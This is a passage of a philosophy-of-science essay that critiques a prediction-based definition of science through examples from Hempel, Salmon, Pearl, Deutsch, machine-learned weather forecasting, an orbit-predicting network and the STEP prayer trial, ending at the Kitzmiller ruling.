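If the first claim is right, ranking models by their predictions should not put good explanations at a disadvantage. Hempel's best illustration is Evangelista Torricelli's explanation of why a suction pump can't raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury about 2.4 feet high (34/14). Torricelli confirmed this with the first mercury barometer.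 Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law then carried a barometer up a mountain, the Puy de Dôme, and found that the column shortened as he climbed, because there was less air above it.

Galileo's account of cannon fire is similar. Gunners already knew that a shot goes farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo derived this from his laws of motion. He also derived something he thought nobody had observed, which is that shots at equal angles above and below 45 degrees, such as 50 and 40, travel equally far.

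Other philosophers offered cases of explanation without prediction. Michael Scriven used the example of paresis, a disease that develops only in people with syphilis, and in few of them. A doctor can apparently explain a patient's paresis by the earlier syphilis, even though the doctor should have predicted that the patient would not develop it. Hempel answered that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. His reply is less decisive than it looks, because buying a ticket does explain why the man won rather than a neighbor who had no ticket.

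The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin pointed out that no scientist had used Darwin's theory to predict the appearance of a new species, though many thought it had great explanatory power. Hempel replied that people confuse the history of evolution, which only describes what happened, with the theory of mutation and natural selection, which explains less of the detail than they think. To explain why the dinosaurs died out, for example, biologists would need many further assumptions about climate and competitors. If those assumptions were enough to make the extinction probable, biologists could also have used them to predict it.

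### The flagpole and its shadow

Hempel's other claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, is in more trouble. Suppose that a flagpole is 10 meters high and the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ = 10 / 0.577 ≈ 17.3 meters

This calculation explains the length of the shadow. A surveyor can also reverse it, measuring the shadow and working out the height of the pole:

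h = s × tan θ = 17.3 × 0.577 ≈ 10 meters

The surveyor has correctly predicted what someone with a tape measure would find, and the argument meets all of Hempel's conditions for an explanation. But the shadow's length of 17.3 meters doesn't explain why the pole is 10 meters high. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the usual reason, which is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

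Salmon also imagined a man, John Jones, who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not, but the pills don't explain why. Jennings can handle this case, because a simpler model, in which no man becomes pregnant, makes the same prediction without the pills. Parsimony doesn't help with the flagpole, since neither calculation contains anything to remove.

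Hempel himself worried about Koplik spots, small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles. Doctors can use them to predict the later symptoms, but nobody would say that a patient had a fever because of the spots. Hempel suspected that a doctor could produce the spots by injecting a little of the virus locally, without causing the full disease. If so, there is no strict law that measles follows the spots, so Hempel's definition would rule out using them to explain the fever. The prediction would still be reliable in practice, since few people would get the spots that way.

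### Pushing the needle down

A barometer raises the same problem in a form that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that someone records the readings and the weather on 1,000 days:

| Reading | Days | Days followed by a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Not low | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All days | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A low reading is an excellent basis for a forecast. Now suppose that someone chooses days by lot and pushes the needle down with a finger. Storms follow on only 20 percent of those days, the same as on all days together, because the finger has no effect on the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference:

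P(storm | low reading) = 0.8

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.2

The word "do" means that someone has set the barometer's reading instead of just observing it. The first number, the probability of a storm given the observed reading, helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. Anyone who relied on it to try to prevent storms by holding up the needle would waste their time, because they need the second number, the probability of a storm when someone sets the reading.

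Collecting more daily records would not reveal the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, different causal arrangements can produce the same statistical pattern. Falling air pressure may cause both the low reading and the storm. Or the low reading may cause the pressure to fall, which then causes the storm. Both models can fit the table perfectly, and would still fit if the records included the air pressure as well. The second is absurd only to people who already know how barometers work. But it implies that storms will follow on 80 percent of the days when someone pushes the needle down, and the first implies 20 percent. If someone does this on ten days and two storms follow, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first model is

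(0.2² × 0.8⁸) / (0.8² × 0.2⁸) = 4⁶ = 4,096

The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of explanation on this kind of difference. He connects explaining something with giving information people could use to manipulate and control it. His theory also accounts for the flagpole example. Sawing the pole in half would halve its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a wall wouldn't change the pole's height.

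### Is that still prediction?

Jennings has a good reply, since he counts the results of experiments as observations. The weather after someone pushes the needle down is therefore an observation, and a model that gets it right ranks above one that gets it wrong, regardless of which explains more. He treats technology the same way. When people press the switch on a television, they predict that it will turn on, and much of science has to be correct for that to happen.

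The reply answers the objection that a definition based on prediction can't distinguish causes from symptoms only if the predictions include the results of actions that nobody will take. If "future observations" in the definition means only the observations people will actually make, then a model that is wrong about what pushing the needle does is no worse for it as long as nobody pushes the needle. A doctor choosing between two drugs for a patient needs to know what each would do, but will see the result of only one. Geologists who blame an asteroid for the extinction of the dinosaurs imply that many dinosaurs would have lived longer if it had missed. They can test parts of this account, for instance by looking for a crater of the right age, but they can't observe what would have happened without the asteroid.

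Jennings could let "predict" cover what people would observe if they acted differently, and nothing else in his account gives him a reason not to. But a model that predicts in this broader sense also provides what Woodward means by an explanation, so Jennings would be leaving out the word "explanation" while keeping much of what it refers to.

### Deutsch's oracle

The physicist David Deutsch argues that perfect prediction, even of the results of every possible action, would not be enough. In "The Theory of Everything", the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, he imagines that an extraterrestrial visitor gives humanity an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but never explains anything. Engineers who wanted to build a spaceship would have to design it before they could ask the oracle about a test flight. If the oracle predicted that the ship would explode on takeoff,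 they would still have to work out why, and how to prevent it. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. He adds that people already have such an oracle, the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment they perform.

He directs this against instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. His example is Steven Weinberg's remark that the important thing is to predict observations such as the images on astronomers' photographic plates, and that it "simply doesn't matter" whether physicists attribute them to gravitational fields or to curved space and time.

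The oracle is less of a problem for Jennings than for someone who cares only about correct answers, because his definition requires parsimonious models and the oracle has no assumptions that anyone could examine or count. Engineers who asked it about thousands of designs and looked for patterns in the answers would be building models in his sense, and many of those models would show which part of the ship to change.

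In another of Deutsch's examples, which is harder for Jennings, someone memorizes a formula that gives the position of every planet at any time. The formula is compact and makes endless predictions, but Deutsch thinks it provides no more understanding of the planets than the astronomical archives do. Jennings could rank the formula below general relativity because it predicts less, since general relativity also covers the bending of starlight. But he could not object that the formula leaves the planets' motions unexplained.

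The physicist James Crutchfield argues in *The dreams of theory* (2014) that compact models "reveal the mechanisms that produce a system's behavior", something he finds missing from neural networks trained to classify data. If he is right, models that meet Jennings's requirement of parsimony will also provide explanations. But one of Crutchfield's own examples suggests that a model can be compact without explaining anything. An animal's metabolic rate, the speed at which it uses energy, rises roughly as the three-quarters power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses about 1,000 times as much energy. An older explanation, based on the ratio of surface area to volume, implied a power of two-thirds, or only about 460 times as much. Biologists knew the three-quarters rule, in the same compact form, for decades before Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed a mechanism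 for it in 1997, based on the branching networks that carry nutrients through the body. Other researchers have since criticized and amended their account.

Deutsch also thinks that scientists need explanations to decide what to test. Anyone could test the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, but nobody bothers, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. Endless other theories are just as testable and just as unpromising. In Jennings's ranking, every untested idea, including the grass cure, starts level with the null model, because it has made no correct predictions and no false ones. Jennings leaves the choice among these ideas to scientists' judgment and "good taste", whereas Deutsch says how they judge, which is by whether a theory explains how its predicted effect would come about.

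He overstates it, though, because researchers have found important treatments without an explanation. In 1747 the Scottish naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different remedies, including cider, vinegar and sea water. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and Lind did not know why. The British navy later issued lemon juice to its crews with great success. In the 1860s it switched to limes, which seemed equally good to people who thought the acid prevented scurvy. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875. The rule that citrus juice prevents scurvy had an excellent record, but only someone who knew what was in the lemons could have said which substitutes were safe. Jennings can rightly call this a failed prediction, but an explanation often lets people see such a failure coming.

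### Babylonian records and Greek geometry

Toulmin thought the history of astronomy showed that prediction and explanation can develop separately. A post on Science 2.0 summarizes his and June Goodfield's argument in *The Fabric of the Heavens*. The Babylonians kept careful records and were skilled at arithmetic, so they could predict events in the sky very well without being able to explain why their methods worked. The Greeks concentrated on theories and explanations, and for a long time were comparatively bad at prediction.

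Toulmin and Goodfield trace the difference partly to politics. Mesopotamia belonged to large, stable empires that needed calendars and omens and employed professional astronomers to provide them. The Greek cities had no central authority and no long tradition of astronomical records. Their philosophers were mostly men of leisure who had to make sense of conflicting myths from Egypt, Mesopotamia and their own people.

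A Babylonian astronomer could forecast the appearances of Venus by looking up what the planet had done eight years earlier, because its cycle nearly repeats after that time. He didn't need to know how Venus moves through space. He had an explanation of a kind, since Babylonian scholars regarded events in the sky as signs from the gods, and they kept performing rituals against the evil of a lunar eclipse even after they learned to predict eclipses. But the gods played no part in the calculation, so Jennings would call them an idle assumption.

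Eudoxus was the leading Greek astronomer of the fourth century BCE. According to an article by the historian Geoffrey Lloyd for the British Academy, his work stood out mainly because he tried to build geometrical models from which he could derive, and so explain, the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets. His models used nested spheres that turned around the Earth. They did not give a full numerical account of these motions, which Greek astronomy lacked until Ptolemy produced one in the second century CE. The spheres also kept each planet at a fixed distance from the Earth, so they could not account for the changes in its brightness.

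In 350 BCE, Jennings would have ranked the Babylonian methods first, and anyone who needed a calendar would have agreed. But later astronomers, including Ptolemy, Copernicus and Kepler, built on the Greek approach of using geometrical models. This is some evidence that looking for explanations helps scientists find models that eventually predict better, but not that they should accept an explanatory model before it predicts better. Geometry alone also wasn't enough, since Ptolemy relied on Babylonian eclipse records to set the numbers in his models.

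### Unification and mechanism

Philosophers who reject Jennings's answer have proposed several other accounts of what an explanation is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews. Philip Kitcher held that scientists explain by unifying, meaning that they derive many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument and so "reduce the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate". On this view, Newton explained more than Ptolemy because he used the same laws for planets, tides and cannonballs. If explanation is unification, Jennings loses very little by leaving it out, because he already judges models by how many predictions they make per assumption.

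Kitcher also tried to account for the flagpole. Scientists already explain the size of things by how they originated and what happened to them afterward, so the pole is 10 meters high because someone made it that way. Deriving sizes from shadows as well would add a pattern of argument but no new conclusions. If scientists used only shadows, they couldn't derive the sizes of objects that don't cast one.

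This works for flagpoles, but the philosopher Eric Barnes found a case where it fails. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so an astronomer can calculate the planets' present positions from their future ones as easily as their future positions from their present ones. The two sets of calculations are equally unified, but people ordinarily think the past explains the future, not the other way around.

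Salmon proposed instead that an explanation traces the physical processes that led to an event. He distinguished real processes from things like shadows by whether they can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball stays there as the ball flies, but a moving shadow distorted by an obstacle regains its shape once it has passed.

But tracing a process isn't enough to show which of its features matter. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard cue gives the ball momentum and a smudge of chalk, and the ball carries both across the table. Only the momentum explains where the balls go after they collide. A player could confirm this by wiping off the chalk and repeating the shot, which is the kind of test Woodward relies on.

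Salmon's account also has trouble with gases. Nobody can trace some 6 × 10²³ molecules through all their collisions to explain why a gas settles at a certain pressure. Even a complete record of their paths would leave out an important part of the explanation, that a vast number of other paths would have produced the same pressure.

These theories conflict, and each has serious counterexamples, so Jennings has some reason not to include any of them in his definition. But none of them makes explanation depend on a listener's feelings. Their failures show that explanation is hard to define, and simplicity is hard to define too.

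### Van Fraassen and the questioner

The Dutch-American philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the most developed defense of a view like Jennings's. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he argued that an explanation is an answer to a "why" question, and that the same words can express different questions. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and another isn't, or why it is no longer straight. Someone who asks in a power station may want to know what purpose the shape serves. An explanation therefore depends on the questioner's interests as well as on the theory and the facts. Van Fraassen concluded that explanation is a use of science rather than an aim of pure science.

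Van Fraassen told a story about a tower whose owner had chosen its height so that its shadow would have a certain length. He suggested that the shadow explains the height in this setting, so even the direction of an explanation depends on the context. Kitcher and Salmon answered convincingly that the owner's wish for such a shadow explains the height. The wish, unlike the shadow, existed before the tower.

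They also complained that van Fraassen put no limits on what could count as a relevant answer. An astrologer could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen could reply that current science recognizes no such influence. But then an explanation has to fit what scientists have found out about the world as well as the questioner's interests.

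In the dispute between Scriven and Hempel over paresis, whether syphilis counts as an explanation depends on what the questioner wants to know. It explains why one patient has paresis when his brother, who never had syphilis, does not. But it doesn't explain why this patient has paresis when most people with syphilis never develop it. Van Fraassen is right that people's interests determine which of these questions they ask. Jennings can dismiss explanation as subjective only if people's interests also determine which answers are correct, and in this case the facts about the disease determine that.

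## Can a model too complex to understand still be science?

Jennings ranks models by their predictions and their simplicity, not by whether anyone understands them. For Galileo's falling balls, the simpler curve also predicted better, so the two standards agreed. But some statistical models with millions of adjustable quantities now predict better than their simpler rivals, and the definition includes no rule for choosing between simplicity and better predictions.

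### Two cultures of statistics

The statistician Leo Breiman described an early form of this conflict in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into an output, such as whether the patient survives. By his estimate, 98 percent of statisticians guessed what was in the box. They might assume that the output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, then use data to estimate the weights. The rest treated the contents as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted new cases accurately. Breiman, who belonged to this minority, thought other statisticians too often drew conclusions about nature from models that fitted it badly.

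Breiman's own method, the random forest, shows that a more accurate model can be harder to understand. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, which a doctor can follow from top to bottom. A random forest combines the answers of many different trees, and nobody can follow them all. Breiman graded a single tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and a forest F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He also pointed out that very different models often predict about equally well, so accurate predictions don't show that a model describes the process that produced the data.

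In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli argued that the two aims can require different models even when a scientist knows the true one. Suppose that ten points with an error variance of 1 scatter around a parabola so flat that the best straight line misses it by a total squared distance of only 0.5. The average squared misfit on ten new points at the same positions is then

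straight line: 10 + 2 + 0.5 = 12.5

parabola: 10 + 3 = 13

As in the calculation behind Akaike's criterion, the new points contribute 10 to the expected error and each fitted quantity adds 1. The line's wrong shape adds another 0.5, but the line has one fewer fitted quantity than the parabola, so it still predicts better. A physicist who wants to know whether the pattern bends should nevertheless fit the parabola. Breiman gave up simplicity to gain accuracy, but in this example the simpler model predicts more accurately despite having the wrong shape.

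### What parsimony stands in for

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues examine how well parsimony works as a stand-in for other qualities that scientists want. They distinguish two meanings of the word. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it can fit only a narrow range of data, like the two-headed coin. It is parsimonious by components if it has few causes, variables or mechanisms. The two usually go together, because each adjustable component makes a model more flexible. But quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many components and still makes extremely precise predictions.

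Simplifying a model improves its accuracy when the simplifying assumptions are right. If most untested drugs have no effect, it makes sense to assume that a new drug has none. It would make less sense to assume that aspirin has no side effects, because aspirin is known to act on the body in several ways. Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at predicting which offenders will commit another crime, but they say that complex models better predict the shapes of proteins and the climate. A model that is too simple can even produce patterns that don't exist. For example, when brain activity changes slowly across space and time, some simple models show oscillations that aren't there.

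Interpretability also has two meanings: understanding how a model works and learning about the world from it. Small decision trees have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first, partly because the doctors could see how the trees worked. But a model with few variables can be easy to follow and still mislead. Lego sets for older children can appear more expensive than sets for younger ones, cheaper, or no different, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

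People can reason with simple models to see what to test next, but they may also keep repeating the narrow experiments those models were designed for. In one computer simulation, communities of scientists that started with inaccurate models ended up with better ones when they chose experiments at random than when they chose experiments to test their current ideas. That result depends on how wrong the starting models are. Galle found Neptune in one night by pointing his telescope near where a model predicted it would be, and he would hardly have found it that quickly by searching at random.

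Simple models usually also save computing time and energy. For example, someone can predict next week's visits to the doctor for flu by using the latest week's figure. But researchers now train large networks to imitate slow simulations in physics and chemistry. These networks take a lot of computing to train but little to run, so the more complex model may use less computing in total over many runs.

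Dubova and colleagues conclude that simple and complex models are complementary, and that scientists can use them at different stages. The traditional approach is to start with a simple model and add to it as the data require. They suggest that scientists could also start with a complex model, which imposes fewer assumptions on the data, and then compress it. Psychologists did something similar with about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment. They first fitted a complex model, then used it to find what their simpler theories of moral judgment had missed. In several studies, compressing a large model gave a better small model than fitting the small one directly to the data.

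If this is right, parsimony is the less important of Jennings's two criteria. It is worth having when it leads to better predictions or something else scientists want, and they have to check in each case whether it does.

### Beyond a perfect fit

Overfitting gets worse as a model gains adjustable quantities, but only up to a point. With ten points and ten quantities, exactly one polynomial passes through every point, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand quantities, infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, so the fitting procedure has to select one. Common procedures tend to select a curve with small coefficients, which in a suitable family of curves is also a smooth one. This curve follows the general pattern and departs from it only close to individual points, so the random errors have little effect on predictions elsewhere. As the model grows, the error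 on new data therefore falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern statisticians call double descent. In an example that Dubova and colleagues reproduce, the data come from a third-degree polynomial. Polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, while those of degree 1 and degree 20 do not.

The dots at the ten measured positions include errors, and both curves fit them equally closely, so the smooth curve is better than the wild one only between those positions. Akaike's criterion would reject the smooth curve, because it counts the quantities in the formula regardless of how the fitting procedure sets them. The model is still simple in a way, but its simplicity comes from the procedure rather than the formula. Researchers don't yet know how well such models do in entirely new settings, which is where Galileo's sixth-degree curve failed.

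### Forecasting without the equations of motion

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a traditional model that uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air will change at points about 9 kilometers apart over the whole globe. On February 25, 2025, it began running a machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the traditional one (ECMWF, 2025). The new model uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

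*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. Repeating this 40 times, with each output fed back in as input, produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single chip. The researchers trained the network on reconstructions of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, without programming in the equations of motion. During training, they adjusted its internal quantities to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and the weather that followed.

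They tested AIFS on the weather of 2023. In the Northern Hemisphere, it was ahead of the physics-based model by 12 to 24 hours in the medium range, so its forecast for six days ahead was about as good as the older model's for five or five and a half. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15 percent lower for most variables. AIFS is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but it underestimates their strength.

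This weakness comes partly from the training. Suppose a town is equally likely to have a clear sky (cloud cover 0) or a completely overcast one (cloud cover 1). A forecast of 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while a forecast of one-half has an average of only 0.25. A network trained to reduce squared error therefore learns to forecast half cover, although the sky will be either clear or overcast. Moldovan and colleagues found this pattern in the cloud forecasts, which had too many middling values and too few extremes.

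An earlier version of AIFS also predicted negative amounts of rain. In some places it predicted more convective rain, which comes from rising warm air, than total rain. That breaks Jennings's rule of internal consistency, since a part cannot exceed the whole. The researchers added a final step that turns negative amounts into zero and makes convective rain a fraction of the total. Keeping total rain from going negative is a correct constraint that came from outside the data, and it made a very complex model more accurate. When the researchers retrained the new version without it, most of the improvement in rain forecasts disappeared.

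Critics expected such models to fail in conditions absent from their training data. In January 2025 a storm broke snowfall records along the US Gulf Coast. The training data held nothing clearly like it, but AIFS forecast the snow ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did. One storm is weak evidence, and a later worldwide comparison found that machine-learned models underestimated record-breaking heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) that this comparison was unfair. It set models that forecast an average against a physics-based model that forecasts one possible course of the weather, and an average is naturally less extreme.

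Wessel and colleagues instead used the heat records of 2022 to compare systems that each produce a range of forecasts. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based system, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2, a machine-learned system. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's misses to about the same level, but its forecasts of extremes still scored worse overall. *Beyond the record* (2026) extends the finding to most of the weather variables examined, including conditions beyond local historical records. The fear that machine-learned models can only repeat the past now looks exaggerated, at least for weather.

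### A network trained on planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict well also learns the law behind what it predicts. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

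They then adapted the network to a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the force as

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers showed the network the correct forces for a small sample of positions in our own solar system and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and had a computer search for the formula that best described the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them wrong, and three of the five did not include the distance at all. When the researchers gave a much simpler program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

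Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate rule of thumb for each sample. The evidence for separate rules is weaker than the evidence for the failure, because a search of this kind always returns some formula. The five strange formulas may have appeared only because the predicted forces were too inaccurate to follow any law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the network's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbors, and it did so poorly. Without a good map of space, it could not compute distances, or the forces that depend on them. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how much of the planet's past the network could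 use.

For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at its present speed, and the last adds the acceleration, a, from the Sun's pull. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only if you can calculate the pull. When Liu and colleagues limited a network to the last two positions, it learned something like Newton's model, and they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly. When they let it use 100 positions, they could read the force less well, but could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, so what it had learned was more like Kepler's model.

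The Kepler-like network predicted better because it fits an ellipse to 100 positions, which averages out the errors. The Newton-like network calculates from only two positions, so an error in either one upsets the whole calculation. Liu and colleagues infer that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding. They also suggest that only the Newton-like network would work in situations very unlike its training data, but they did not test this. If they are right, Jennings can prefer that network without a separate standard of understanding, because it would predict better across a wider set of situations.

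### Are these models science?

A model too complex to understand can arguably still be science. Jennings counts any construct that predicts observations as a model, and the definition doesn't require that a person can follow its workings. AIFS makes definite weather forecasts that anyone can check within days, and it ranks above a serious rival. Nobody can fully follow that rival either, since it is a huge program with many approximations for clouds and other things too small for its grid.

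If AIFS is science, then "parsimonious" can only mean no larger than the accuracy requires, and a model with a billion adjustable quantities might qualify. Many trained networks fail even this lenient test, because researchers can compress them without losing accuracy. Before training, a network has many adjustable quantities but assumes little about the atmosphere. Training fixes those quantities, and each fixed value becomes an assumption about how the weather behaves. Jennings, who asks for few assumptions, would have to decide whether to judge the network before or after training.

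Another answer is that such models are technology. Jennings says that science develops models with predictive power, while technology uses them to build devices that serve some function. He adds that the distinction is clear in principle but not in practice. Thomas Edison, for example, was trying to improve the light bulb when he noticed a current flowing to an extra electrode inside it. He saw no use for the effect, which later led to the vacuum tube.

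By this distinction, developing AIFS is science and issuing a storm warning with it is technology, whether or not anyone understands the model. A critic could reply that AIFS is a device for exploiting an older model, because ECMWF used its physics-based model to reconstruct the weather in the training data and still uses it to estimate the starting conditions for each forecast. That objection is becoming weaker, since ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes work to run a system in real time that forecasts directly from observations, without such an estimate.

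The reply fits the orbit network much better. Its training and test data both came from simulations based on Newton's laws, so it predicted the output of a known model, not observations of real planets. If it is useful, it is as a fast substitute for that model. "Parsimonious" would then mean what an engineer might mean by it, that a model takes little computation to run. AIFS would easily meet that definition despite its size.

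A stricter answer is that a large model becomes science only once it predicts many different kinds of observation. The orbit network lacked this breadth. Newton's law covers tides, cannonballs and comets as well as planets, and an astronomer can apply it to a new problem without millions of new examples. AIFS already forecasts wind, temperature, rain, cloud and soil moisture, and ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes a prototype that adds waves, sea ice and the ocean surface. But all of these belong to one planet in its recent climate, whereas researchers have adapted physics-based models to Mars.

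Requiring breadth of every scientific model is too strict for Jennings. He counts a road map, which predicts only street signs, and Hooke's law, which covers only springs and other elastic things, as models that scientists can test and rank. Breadth works better as a way of ranking models that already count as science. "Parsimonious" then means what Jennings means by it when he compares relativity with the ether, making many predictions from few assumptions. By that measure the orbit network does very badly, because it uses 109 million fitted quantities to cover a small part of what Newton's law covers with one constant. The comparison is closer for weather, because nobody has a short law that can forecast next week's rain.

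## Without a rule of naturalism, what keeps supernatural claims out of science?

Jennings uses the word "model" broadly enough to cover both a story about a god who sends storms and a network with a billion adjustable quantities. Many scientists and philosophers would exclude the god under methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists may appeal only to natural causes, whatever else may exist. (Metaphysical naturalism is the stronger belief that nothing supernatural exists.) Jennings rejects the rule but expects his own standards to exclude most of the same claims.

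### Jennings's objection

A rule that limits science to natural causes needs a definition of "natural". People commonly call something natural if science has described it and supernatural if it hasn't. Jennings points out that this makes the rule circular, because science becomes the study of whatever science has described. What counts as natural also changes as science describes more. Lightning was supernatural to people who thought Zeus threw it, and became natural once physicists described it as electricity.

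Jennings also thinks the rule gives the wrong reason for rejecting "God made it that way". That answer fails mainly because it predicts nothing. It also needs a new assumption for every fact, since nobody can work out the electron's mass from the claim that God chose the proton's. "It is that way because it is that way" has the same faults, though it doesn't mention God.

Some supernatural claims do make predictions. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his disciples that with faith the size of a mustard seed they could move a mountain, and Jennings notes that anyone could see a mountain move. Under Deuteronomy's test for prophets, a prophecy that doesn't come true did not come from God. Jennings wants scientists to consider any supernatural model that makes clear and precise predictions, and to reject it only after examining it.

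Jennings illustrates this with an anecdote in which Napoleon asks the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace why his books on the motions of the planets never mention God, and Laplace replies that he had no need of that hypothesis. Jennings cites only Wikiquote for the exchange, which may never have happened in that form. But Newton had suspected that the planets' pulls on one another would gradually disturb their orbits until God had to put them right. In the 1780s Laplace showed that one of the most worrying disturbances, in the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, reverses itself over a cycle of about 900 years. Astronomers could drop God's repairs without a rule forbidding them, because a calculation had made them unnecessary.

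### Praying for heart patients

Jennings mentions the claim that prayer works as a supernatural claim that researchers have tested. Of four trials of prayer for heart patients, two found a benefit, but critics objected to how the researchers had assigned patients and analyzed the data. The other two found no benefit but had too few patients to rule one out. Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) then reported a larger and more careful trial in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*.

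Between 1998 and 2000, the researchers enrolled 1,802 patients who were about to have coronary bypass surgery at six American hospitals, and used sealed envelopes to assign them at random to three groups. Two Catholic communities and one Protestant community prayed for the patients on their lists for 14 days, starting the night before surgery. The people praying knew only each patient's first name and last initial. They added to their usual prayers a request for "a successful surgery with a quick, healthy recovery and no complications". The nurses who recorded complications over the 30 days after surgery did not know which group each patient was in.

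| On the prayer lists? | What the patients knew | Patients | Patients with a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | That people might or might not pray for them | 604 | 315 (52%) |
| No | That people might or might not pray for them | 597 | 304 (51%) |
| Yes | That people would pray for them | 601 | 352 (59%) |

The effect of the prayers themselves shows up in the comparison between the two uncertain groups. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of ten percentage points, but the patients on the prayer lists had a complication rate 1.23 points higher than the others. The standard error of that difference is about 2.88 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The likelihood ratio in favor of no effect, compared with a ten-point fall, is approximately

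exp{½ × [(1.23 + 10)² − 1.23²] / 2.88²} ≈ 1,800

The same calculation for a two-point fall gives a ratio of only 1.7, so the trial is strong evidence against a large benefit but hardly any against a small one.

Patients who knew that people were praying for them did worse than patients on the prayer lists who were unsure whether anyone was. Benson and colleagues have no clear explanation for this and think it may be due to chance. They also think chance may explain why, among the unsure patients, 18 percent of those on the prayer lists had a major complication, compared with 13 percent of the others. A gap of that size in prayer's favor would have deserved the same caution.

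The trial tested extra prayer from strangers. At least 95 percent of the patients in each group expected friends, relatives or members of their congregation to pray for them anyway, and the researchers thought it would be unethical to ask those people to stop. If those prayers already helped, prayers from a few dozen strangers might have added little. The strangers would also normally have known more about the patient, chosen their own words and received news of the patient's progress.

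Benson and colleagues say that their study cannot settle whether God exists or answers prayers. Duhem's problem also applies here, because nobody can predict a complication rate from God's existence without auxiliary assumptions, such as that God grants requests of this kind, grants more of them when more people ask, and does so even when a researcher has drawn up the list at random. The result counts against the combination of God's existence and these assumptions. A believer can keep the rest by supposing that God refuses to take part in experiments, but a God who might or might not cooperate is compatible with any result, so the claim then predicts nothing about future trials.

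Some religious people never predicted that prayer would lower complication rates. Relias Media's *Study says* quotes J. Vincent Guss, a hospital chaplain, who objected that research testing this treats prayer as a medical technique, which in his view it is not. Two members of the research team, the scientist Jeffery Dusek and the chaplain Dean Marek, told the Harvard Gazette (2006) that there were enough stories of prayer aiding recovery to justify studying it scientifically. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Nurses can count complications to help test whether prayer lowers their rate, without first deciding whether the cause would be natural.

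### The ruling in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*

A strict rule of naturalism was defended most publicly in an American court. In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, decided that ninth-grade biology students should hear a statement describing evolution as a theory and not a fact. The statement referred them to a book on intelligent design, the view that an intelligent agent produced living things with their main features already in place. Parents sued, because the US Constitution bars public schools from promoting religion. After a six-week trial, Judge John E. Jones ruled for the parents in December 2005.

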